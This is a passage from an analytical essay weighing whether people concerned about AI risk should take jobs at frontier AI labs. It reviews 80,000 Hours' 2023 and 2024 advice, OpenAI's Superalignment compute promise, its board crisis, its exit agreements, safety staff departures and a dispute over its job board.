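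Taking the job does less harm if someone else would otherwise have done it, but how much less depends on how the company hires. If it has one post to fill and the runner-up is 90% as good, hiring the new employee adds only a tenth of their work to the company's total. If it hires everyone above a certain standard, the new employee replaces nobody and all of their work is extra. A company with many applicants could be hiring either way. In 2026 The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three AI labs most in demand, but a popular employer can still be short of the people it wants. The runner-up may also join a rival and speed that company up instead.

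People who use the replaceability argument should apply it to safety jobs too. If someone else would have done nearly the same safety research, the person's later work does less good than it seems to. Replaceability favours the strategy only if safety organisations would find it harder than labs to replace the person.

### Learning somewhere else

Mowshowitz's main objection to 80,000 Hours' advice was that people can learn a lot about AI at almost any other company that builds AI products, while contributing orders of magnitude less to the danger. He therefore thought it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shared his concerns to join OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital while directly building the systems they feared.

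He still approved of safety jobs at labs if the person had checked that the work was real safety work and would not end up as capabilities work. He would also consider a job at Anthropic for someone who had investigated the company independently and was willing to quit as soon as it asked them to do something bad. He called himself a moderate because he had recently heard reasonable people say that nobody should have anything to do with these labs.

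Mowshowitz also doubted that people need career capital in the usual sense. He thought that in AI, people who have the skills and can build things will get into the right places without a famous employer on their CV. He warned that spending several years accumulating status changes people, so they seldom leave with the aims they had when they arrived. He gave no data for this last claim in the interview, but his point about other employers does not depend on it.

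Wiblin replied that the published advice was "it's complicated". He said the people 80,000 Hours consults tend to agree on most career questions, but their views on this one covered the whole range. Some whose judgement he respected thought it was insane not to take almost any job at a leading lab. This disagreement explains why 80,000 Hours was cautious, but it does not answer Mowshowitz's question about why a learner should choose a lab over a safer place to learn. 80,000 Hours partly accepted Mowshowitz's point in its August 2024 revision, which lists companies that build AI products without bringing transformative AI closer, some of them in medicine, as places to learn machine learning. It also mentions software engineering at a large technology firm as a way to gain relevant skills.

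Other critics think even safety research at a lab does more harm than good. One of them wrote to 80,000 Hours in 2023 about its job board, then published the complaint in 2024. The board described its listings as handpicked to help readers with the world's most pressing problems, but they included IT support and product jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, with no warning about either company. The critic argued that labs use their safety teams to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic people. The critic also argued that if advisers stopped recommending labs, a whole community might realise it needed to restrict them. 80,000 Hours removed one listing that seemed more focused on capabilities than it had at first. It disagreed that technical safety research at labs was harmful overall and said even a job outside safety could be the best career step for some readers.

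The critic's argument against the job listings was stronger than the argument against doing safety research at labs. Someone who arrives from a job board may never see the warnings in a long career review, and learning is a weak reason to take an IT support job at a lab. But if labs are going to build powerful AI anyway, somebody inside has to make it safe. Critics who want safety researchers to stay away need to explain how outsiders could do that work, or how an empty safety team would make the labs stop.

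Another opponent, who advises every software engineer against joining a frontier lab, argued that labs are a poor training ground because they now set such a high standard for machine learning researchers that anyone they hire can probably already do good research elsewhere. The opponent also described labs as chaotic, with high turnover and little time for mentoring. The argument came without figures, and someone good enough for a lab may still have a lot to learn there. But if it is even roughly right, labs don't hire the people who could learn most from working there.

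A defender of the labs replied that if a lab has a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), one person who raised that to 20.01% would have done an enormous amount of good. A critic then asked what would happen if nonprofit researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the same problem. Suppose that either success is enough and the two are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is the lab's chance and b is the nonprofits' chance. Raising a by 0.01 percentage points adds 0.002 points to the total. Speeding AI up enough to reduce b by 0.0025 points cancels that gain. The defender thought that no realistic speed-up would do that much damage. Both were discussing safety research at a lab, which at least raises a directly. Someone who is there to learn may only be reducing b, in the hope of raising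 it again after leaving.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of safety work is worth 1 from someone without lab experience and 2 from someone with it. A person has T = 10 working years. They spend t = 3 of them at a lab, where they do harm h a year, and then leave for safety work with probability p. If they do not leave, their remaining years add nothing.

The plan is worth 2p(T − t) − ht on average, while going straight into safety work is worth T. The net gain from going to the lab first is therefore

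2p(T − t) − ht − T = 14p − 3h − 10.

If the lab work does no harm, the person has to be at least 71% likely to leave (p = 0.71) for the plan to make up for three years without safety work. If a year at the lab does half as much harm as an ordinary year of safety work does good (h = 0.5), they have to be at least 82% likely to leave. Once h is above about 1.33, the plan doesn't break even, even if they are certain to leave.

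This simple comparison favours the lab because it assumes that people who go straight into safety work learn nothing in ten years. Suppose they also improve, though less than people at the lab, and their work is worth 1.5 a year after the first three years. Going straight into safety work is worth 3 + 7 × 1.5 = 13.5. The table gives the probability of leaving the lab at which the two choices are equally good. The values of 0.05 and 0.3 for h come from the earlier figures for fields of 6,000 and 1,000 people, assuming that an hour of acceleration does as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good.

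| Harm per year at the lab (h) | Only lab work improves skills | Safety work improves them too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | lab never better |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | lab never better |
| 1 | 0.93 | lab never better |

The assumption about how much people would learn elsewhere matters more than a moderate change in the harm. Suppose three harmless years at an ordinary AI company, Mowshowitz's alternative, make later safety work worth 1.8 a year, and people leave either kind of company with probability 0.8. The ordinary company is worth 0.8 × 7 × 1.8, or about 10.1, and the lab is worth 11.2 − 3h, so the lab is better only if h is below about 0.37. Someone who thinks labs teach much more than this calculation assumes could reasonably conclude that the lab is better.

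The formula also favors the lab job by counting only three years of harm, even for people who stay for all ten. If they go on doing harm, the break-even probability at h = 0.5 rises from 0.82 to 0.86. The formula undervalues the job for people who stay but move to the company's safety team, because it counts their later work as worth nothing, and for people who donate a large part of their pay. It also leaves out the possibilities that an overhang makes h smaller than it looks and that the skills do not transfer. The result depends on the length of the career too. With six years left instead of ten, someone who does no harm and is certain to leave only breaks even.

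### Doing harm now to do good later

Even if the learning outweighs the harm, it may be wrong to harm other people for a later benefit. 80,000 Hours discusses this in general terms, with examples from finance, factory farming and politics. By default, it advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. The job may violate somebody's rights, do hidden damage to the person's character or reputation, or bring less benefit than expected. People who stand to gain money or status, as well-paid lab employees do, should be especially suspicious of their own estimates. There is often a harmless job that is almost as good. And someone who thinks that only consequences matter should allow for being wrong, since only 23.6% of 931 professional philosophers in a survey accepted or leaned towards that view.

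80,000 Hours allows exceptions. Its extreme example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 of his Jewish workers. But Schindler deliberately ran his factory badly so that it would produce less, and someone who joins a lab to learn would defeat the purpose of joining if they worked badly.

From its reading of the philosophical literature, 80,000 Hours got the rough impression that many people think it permissible to do harm when the benefits are 100 times as large. People who care mainly about consequences might accept 10 times, and those who care more about duties and rights might demand over 1,000. Benefits perhaps 2 to 5 times as large as the harm may be enough when the harm is a side effect rather than the means to the benefit.

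Speeding AI up looks like a side effect of learning at a lab, because an engineer would learn just as much if the company threw away everything the engineer built. In the first version of the worked example, with h = 0.5 and a person who is certain to leave, the harm is 1.5 and the gain over going straight into safety work is 4, or 2.7 times the harm. That ratio is within the range for side effects but far below 100. At p = 0.9 it falls to 1.7, which is too low even for a side effect.

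Consent is a bigger problem, because almost none of the people whom a catastrophe would kill have agreed to the risk. When a job's benefits are less than 100 times its harms, 80,000 Hours tells readers to check whether the people affected consent, and says it is probably best not to take the job if they don't. Applied strictly, this would rule out most capabilities jobs taken to build skills. Few people would go that far, because it would also rule out a lot of ordinary work that puts strangers at some risk.

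When 80,000 Hours revised its career review in August 2024, it still gave no general rule for such cases, but said it would be too dogmatic to forbid every harm that is part of a plan to do more good. It advised readers to try hard to build career capital somewhere else first, and to talk to other people before deciding they could not.

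## What happened at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024?

A month after 80,000 Hours published its career review, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power, or compute, to research on controlling very advanced AI. This gave people more reason to think that the company took safety seriously.

### The promise of July 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher formerly of DeepMind. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction. OpenAI gave itself four years to find a way to control such systems and dedicated 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the work.

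The promise was looser than it sounded. It covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's supply doubled every year, for example, the same amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem as a whole and expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

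### The board dismisses Sam Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. It did so on Friday 17 November 2023. The board said a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (O'Brien, 2023), but it gave no examples. OpenAI named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). Sutskever, a director, had voted for the dismissal.

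Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day in support of Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered Altman and his allies their own research group. By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever also signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted against him, left the board.

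About 97% of the staff signed, so many safety staff must have signed too. They had good reasons to object, since the board had removed a popular leader and would not explain why. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered an employee share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. We can't tell from the signatures which reason mattered more to each person.

Outsiders also waited months to hear how much of the dispute was about safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, denied that a disagreement about safety had caused Altman's dismissal. In May 2024, Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about the company's safety processes. According to Fortune (2024), she also said he had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

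OpenAI responded with an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024, the company announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The inquiry produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the lawyers reached their conclusion or how much weight they gave to complaints like Toner's.

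### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, leaving Leike to run the team. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that a lack of compute had delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, until they reached a "breaking point". OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

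Four days later, Kahn published accounts from about six people who knew the team's work. All said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

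Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares if OpenAI identified them. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at around 1% or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That could have been consistent with the loosest reading of the promise, in which most of the compute came in the fourth year. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so it could only have kept the promise by giving the compute to other teams.

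Altman and Brockman replied by publicly thanking Leike and saying that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models became more powerful. They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI also said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research division so that they would not be isolated. Holmes took this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model may well have more influence on it, but they may also find it harder to protect time for problems that no current product has.

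### How the exit agreements worked

On the same day as Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed what OpenAI required of people who left. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity, which vested in stages. Employees usually regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already received. But OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could sell their equity only when the company organised a sale.

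When they left, OpenAI gave them a contract with a non-disparagement agreement in it. The terms, as Vox and other outlets reported them, worked like this:

- Leavers had to promise never to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.
- If they refused to sign, or signed and then broke the promise, they could lose all their vested equity, which Futurism, quoting Vox, describes as likely to be worth millions of dollars.
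- The company's documents allowed 60 days to sign, but in at least two cases the papers expired after seven. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI resisted.
- One leaver who turned down the first contract and sought legal advice received a different warning. If he did not sign, he could keep his equity but would not be able to take part in future sales.

This last threat could be nearly as effective as taking the equity away, because shares are of little use to someone who cannot sell them. Departing employees could not mention the agreement, so they could not warn anyone thinking of joining. An applicant in 2023 who followed 80,000 Hours' advice to be financially ready to leave had no way of knowing about the largest cost of leaving.

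Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign. This put his equity at risk but left him free to criticise the company. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. Almost everyone before him had apparently signed and kept quiet. His refusal led to Piper's reporting, and other former employees then gave her documents.

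Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May, Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Business Insider noted that on 10 April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers giving OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had signed documents tying equity to the agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a meeting on 22 May at which Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered employees' questions.

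A signature does not prove that Altman had read the clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not show whether Markov was right.

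On 23 May 2024, OpenAI withdrew most of the terms. It told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

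OpenAI was less definite about share sales. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they went to work, and that it did not expect this to change. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let people sell if they refused to sign or if they criticised the company.

### The "right to warn" letter and the safety staff who left

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about the risks of AI. They wanted companies to let employees raise such concerns without fear of retaliation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report in which the group accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first and of using hardball tactics to keep workers quiet.

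The group gave few details in public. Sherwood News noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories may or may not have had stronger evidence that they could not reveal because of agreements OpenAI required its employees to sign. OpenAI had already said it was removing some of the harsher terms.

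*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate from that August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. Those who had gone included Collin Burns, Markov and John Schulman, another co-founder. Kokotajlo said they had not coordinated their departures and described them as people "individually giving up". He also said that researchers had become afraid to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish.

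Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, made this count four months after he left. The number also depends on who is included, since Kahn put the Superalignment team alone at about 25 people when it ended. Kokotajlo did not know everyone's reasons for leaving, and some researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial. It had also created a safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August.

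The loss of so many safety staff would matter to people who follow 80,000 Hours' advice, because they take the danger from AI seriously. Many prominent AI researchers would not have been alarmed even if the estimate was exact. Goldman names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought the danger was overhyped and AGI was still decades away.

Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He said he had learned useful things there and had probably made a positive difference, but he wished he had left sooner, because he had already been considering it before the board crisis. He also said that what counts as a reasonable view at such a company depends on what most colleagues think and on their incentives, so he was not surprised that AI companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race to AGI.

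### The closure of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for more powerful AI. Miles Brundage, who led it, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the team closed. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, the rest joined various teams, and some of their projects went to a team called Mission Alignment.

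In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. He wanted to publish more freely than he could at a company under so much scrutiny. He wanted to be less biased, and less easily dismissed as an industry voice when he told governments how fast AI was improving. He had also already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's, and he did not accuse the company of bad faith.

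Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He still recommended working at OpenAI in many or most cases, especially on safety and security, but also on capabilities research and products for people who would use their influence to make that work safer.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set safety policies for outside developers using OpenAI's models, and later studied tests for dangerous capabilities and how to govern AI agents. She told colleagues that after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she no longer saw a place for her kind of work inside the company. She said she was also unsettled by changes over the previous year and the loss of many people who had shaped the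 company's culture. She thanked OpenAI for supporting unusual and neglected research, and said she had learned a great deal.

### What the 2023 advice had assumed

80,000 Hours' advice worked best if a company inclined towards safety stayed that way while people built skills there. The board crisis is the strongest evidence against relying on a company to do so. Within five months of the career review, three of the directors most concerned about AGI safety had lost their seats, and the board had been unable to get rid of a chief executive whom the staff and Microsoft wanted to keep.

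It is less clear that OpenAI's leaders had changed. Leike had long disagreed with them, and the team may have been short of compute from the start, so outsiders may have misjudged the company in 2023. That would be worse for applicants, who could notice a change after joining and leave, but may have nothing to compare the company with if they could not judge it in the first place.

The Superalignment team's experience matters most to people who plan to do safety work at a lab, or to move into it from a capabilities job, which Expert 1 thought a fair share of employees could do. If the team did not get its compute despite a published promise of 20%, a recruiter's assurance is weak evidence that a safety team will get what it needs. An applicant would learn more by asking how much compute the team used last quarter and who can turn down a request for more. An engineer who only wanted to learn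 how to train large models could still have done so at OpenAI, but with fewer colleagues nearby who worried about the risks.

The review also suggested that employees who objected to a company's behaviour could blow the whistle or resign. Until May 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI risked losing most of what they had earned if they publicly explained why. Former employees who had signed could praise the company but not criticise it, so the public accounts available to advisers and applicants were probably more favourable than private opinion when 80,000 Hours wrote its review. Most of them have been free to criticise OpenAI since May 2024, though not to reveal confidential information. Other companies had their own restrictions.

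## How did the advice change after the events at OpenAI?

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours replaced the career review it had published fourteen months earlier. It had surveyed experts a third time, and it now called the review an in-depth investigation rather than a medium-depth one. In the version Arden Koehler posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours said it wanted to explain why, despite its new concerns, it still thought some people should work for these companies. It had already cut back the OpenAI jobs on its job board, and in July it had answered critics who wanted it to remove the rest.

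### The August 2024 review

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with high potential to reduce risk | Many | Some |
| Other advantages | Career capital; a chance to shape the lab's governance, security and standards | Career capital; high pay and prestige |
| Drawbacks | Fierce competition for places; risk of helping to build harmful systems; stress | Risk of building or accelerating systems that could cause extreme harm; financial and social incentives that make it harder to think objectively; stress |
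| Ordinary jobs | Many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm | The overwhelming majority of jobs probably accelerate AI |
| Companies' attitude to the risks | "Increasingly concerned" | "At least somewhat concerned" |
| Verdict | It's complicated | It's complicated |

The biggest change was in the advice about ordinary jobs. In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed a few positions to avoid, which implied that most others were acceptable. In 2024, it said that nearly every job at these companies speeds up AI development, either directly through research and engineering or indirectly by winning customers and investors. The positions to avoid now included jobs in product, design and communications. It recommended considering a short list of jobs: technical safety research and engineering, some governance research and advocacy, the design of company policies for releasing models safely,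 and information security. It made an exception for people who felt "awesome" about a company's leadership.

80,000 Hours also offered a rule of thumb: don't do work if one of its primary effects is to bring transformative AI sooner. It thought this rule "pretty reasonable" as long as nobody knows how to build such systems safely, though not always decisive. The rule can allow safety research that also happens to make models more useful. Taking a capabilities job to learn and then leave is much harder to justify under it, because an engineer who takes the job for the training still does capabilities work all day. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend such jobs. The new version omits that guess from its main text and has only the footnote, which is wary of doing harm now for the sake of later good.

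80,000 Hours also lowered its hopes for influence from inside. It no longer listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as an advantage, and it warned that complaining, whistleblowing or resigning would in many cases make no difference, or could backfire. A commenter on the forum described a similar experience at a software company. After representing about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, the commenter faced intimidating meetings with the personnel department over trivial internal comments, of a kind that others had made without trouble, and held back from speaking out in future. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours had guessed that many of the top companies would lobby for measures that reduce existential risk. In its 2024 review, it still thought that governance staff often do useful work, but pointed out that they are helping a company to shape the rules for itself and its competitors.

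80,000 Hours softened its advice on who should apply. In 2023, it had said that people who are unusually sensitive to social pressure, or not prepared to leave, should probably not work at an AI company. In 2024, it said only that people without these problems would be a better fit. It also dropped its target of 6 to 12 months' savings, although events at OpenAI had just shown how expensive leaving could be. It added that people should be vigilant and inclined to question the effect of their work, whereas it had previously said they should be comfortable with morally ambiguous decisions.

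Some of the new warnings were practical. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. It told employees to notice if the company changed their role or steered them towards a harmful one, and to keep friends whose income does not depend on the company's success. OpenAI had stopped tying non-disparagement agreements to equity, but 80,000 Hours warned that another company might find its own way to restrain former employees.

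### Which companies to trust

80,000 Hours dropped its statement that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". It now counted Meta as a fourth leading company and said that Meta, unlike the others, had not expressed concern about catastrophic risks. It thought people worried about those risks would do much better at a company that acknowledged them and had teams working on them.

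Three concerns about OpenAI followed. During the board crisis, Altman had appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's mission would not have bound them. The company was trying to end the nonprofit's direct control. It had also reportedly failed to give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

80,000 Hours did not tell readers to avoid OpenAI. It referred them to AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on their safety-related behaviour. At that time the site ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. OpenAI therefore scored better than DeepMind, even though 80,000 Hours discussed its worries about OpenAI in the most detail and raised no specific concern about DeepMind. It may have had more to say about OpenAI because people who left that company had talked, while people who left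 DeepMind mostly had not. A scorecard of public behaviour also gives credit for published policies, which OpenAI had.

80,000 Hours expected competition to make the companies more alike, since all were under commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly. It advised applicants to judge a company by its spending and deals rather than its statements. Managers and colleagues would mostly be honest about their work, but they had chosen to work there because they believed in the company. This is good advice, but hard for an applicant to follow. For example, outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was giving the Superalignment team the chips it had promised.

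### What stayed the same

80,000 Hours kept its verdict of "it's complicated" and repeated word for word its claim that these jobs are "among the best and most robust ways to gain AI-specific career capital". It still thought career capital can matter more than direct impact for people just starting out, and added that it can also matter a great deal for people switching careers. It discussed the drawbacks at greater length, covering conflicts of interest, pay that makes it hard to leave, and employers who might distrust a former lab employee. It concluded that for many people the career capital was still among the best they could get for AI safety.

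The advice now gave a weaker reason for not worrying too much about character. It said only that companies were at least somewhat concerned about the risks, so an employee's views were unlikely to reverse completely. But a smaller change could also spoil the plan, because someone who comes to think that the danger is real but that their own company is handling it well enough may never leave.

The review therefore rated AI companies very highly as places to learn but warned readers away from most of the jobs there. Learning in a safety or security job would avoid this conflict, but 80,000 Hours noted that companies find these jobs hard to fill because they require a lot of skill, a thorough understanding of the risks and sometimes many years of experience. Beginners, who have the most to gain from the training, are the least likely to get them. Jobs that are easier to get are more likely to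 be excluded by the rule of thumb.

For these people, the most useful addition was probably a list of other employers. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had mentioned doctorates and startups and said little else about alternatives. It now recommended:

- government bodies, above all those now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute;
- think tanks that study AI policy, among them the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI;
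- nonprofit research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research;
- academic groups at universities such as Cambridge, MIT and Berkeley.

80,000 Hours thought people could develop many of the same skills in government, which has trouble recruiting because it can't match the companies' salaries. That makes government jobs more attractive to applicants who care about impact, since whoever would be hired instead is less likely to be nearly as good. As in 2023, 80,000 Hours gave no figures on how much people learn in government or at the companies.

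One commenter under 80,000 Hours' forum post thought the summary was too easy to read as permission to take these jobs, because readers who consider themselves smart and moral would assume that the warnings about incentives applied to everyone else. The commenter suggested adding "err on the side of not joining", or saying that 80,000 Hours wouldn't recommend these jobs to 95% of the people who could get them. Another commenter suggested that people guard against self-deception by giving away at least the difference between a lab salary and the pay for safety work elsewhere. Someone who does this can be surer that they took the job because they thought it would do good. Since following the rule means giving up a lot of money, it is a better test than asking people whether they are sensitive to incentives.

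### The dispute over the job board

On 3 July 2024, while the old review was still online, forum user Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that effective altruist organisations should stop giving OpenAI free help with recruitment. Raemon's main reasons were the broken promise on computing power, the secret non-disparagement agreements, Toner's account of Altman's dealings with the board, and the opinion of several former employees that OpenAI was not on track to handle AGI safely.

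Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI if they had a definite plan for coping with its culture. But Raemon thought this took great skill and a lot of inside knowledge, and that a job board was a poor way to find people with both. Raemon objected less to the career review, which at least set out the considerations, though its description of OpenAI now seemed false. To regain Raemon's trust, OpenAI would have to make a sacrifice that a company seeking only good publicity would not make. Raemon would count Altman's departure as such a sacrifice, but not an apology from him.

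Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied within two hours that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize existential safety. He said that since the news stories about a month earlier, the board had listed only OpenAI's jobs in information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's openings. He argued that security staff would be doing good work whatever OpenAI's leaders were like, because even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and stopping them makes the world safer. He also thought safety researchers could do important work there, even if they had little power and were a lower priority than capabilities teams.

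This was a significant retreat for 80,000 Hours, which as late as February 2024 had still defended listing lab jobs outside safety as a possible career step. It no longer made that argument for OpenAI, so anyone who wanted to build skills in an ordinary engineering job there would have to find the opening without 80,000 Hours' help.

Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a capabilities job with a safety label, and took OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher as an example. The duties were mostly writing code to train models and running experiments, and the advertisement sought people who wanted to "push the frontiers" of what language models could do. Raemon put the chance that it was really a capabilities job at 60%. Barnes judged it by the description of the team, whose stated purpose was to make AI follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise it directly.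 He did not expect such descriptions to be plain lies. He named two things that would count against listing a team's jobs:

- the team publishes no relevant safety research within about a year;
- the company changes the team's stated goal to give safety less weight.

These tests are better than none because anyone can check them. But the Superalignment team would have passed both, since it published safety research and kept its stated goal to the end. It lacked computing power, which neither test measures. Raemon made the related point that OpenAI's broken promise was a reason not to rely on the company's descriptions of its own jobs.

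Two of the objections concerned what people would learn. Raemon thought employees in jobs with a misleading safety label would pick up a distorted idea of AI safety, which would make them worse researchers. A commenter called Rebecca added that it is hard to build career capital as a technical researcher without the resources to do research, and that people without them end up learning how to form alliances instead. Neither gave examples of people whose skills had suffered, and Kokotajlo later said he had learned useful things at OpenAI. Still, if they are right, people may learn less from the safety jobs that stayed on the job board than the career review suggests.

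### Does a listing count as an endorsement?

Barnes said that listing a job was not an endorsement of the employer. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that many readers would take it as one, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good with their careers and does in effect endorse many of the organisations it lists. He suggested two sections, one for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a wider one for any job that might do good. He said a survey could change his mind if it found that fewer than 10% of the job board's visitors thought 80,000 Hours was more or less endorsing the employers.

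Jeff Kaufman defended the existing approach, arguing that the board endorses individual jobs rather than organisations, and that the right person in the right job can do a lot of good at a harmful organisation. But he too would favour two sections if many visitors were newcomers who ignored disclaimers. The two men mainly disagreed about how visitors understood the listings, which a short questionnaire could have settled.

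A commenter named Elizabeth questioned whether anyone needed the listing. She argued that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, so a person who learned about its safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to be much use in one. She thought the listing might instead persuade people who already knew about the job but were hesitating, by associating it with 80,000 Hours' good reputation. Disclaimers might even make this worse, because readers would wonder how good a job must be for 80,000 Hours to advertise it at such a dangerous company. She made an exception for security specialists, who might never have thought of applying to OpenAI.

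Kaufman conceded that listing the safety jobs had little value, because nearly everyone suited to them would already know about them, but he also saw little harm in listing them. Elizabeth's argument is hard to rebut in the case of senior researchers, but it is weaker for people with the right skills who have not yet decided to work on AI safety, if the job board reaches many of them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wanted 80,000 Hours to be much blunter. He compared it to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it can't give a bad rating. As a warning, he recalled the people who had trusted the effective altruism community's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Habryka drafted a disclaimer in which he compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does or using its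 expertise to make less harmful products. He advised against every job at OpenAI outside safety and computer security.

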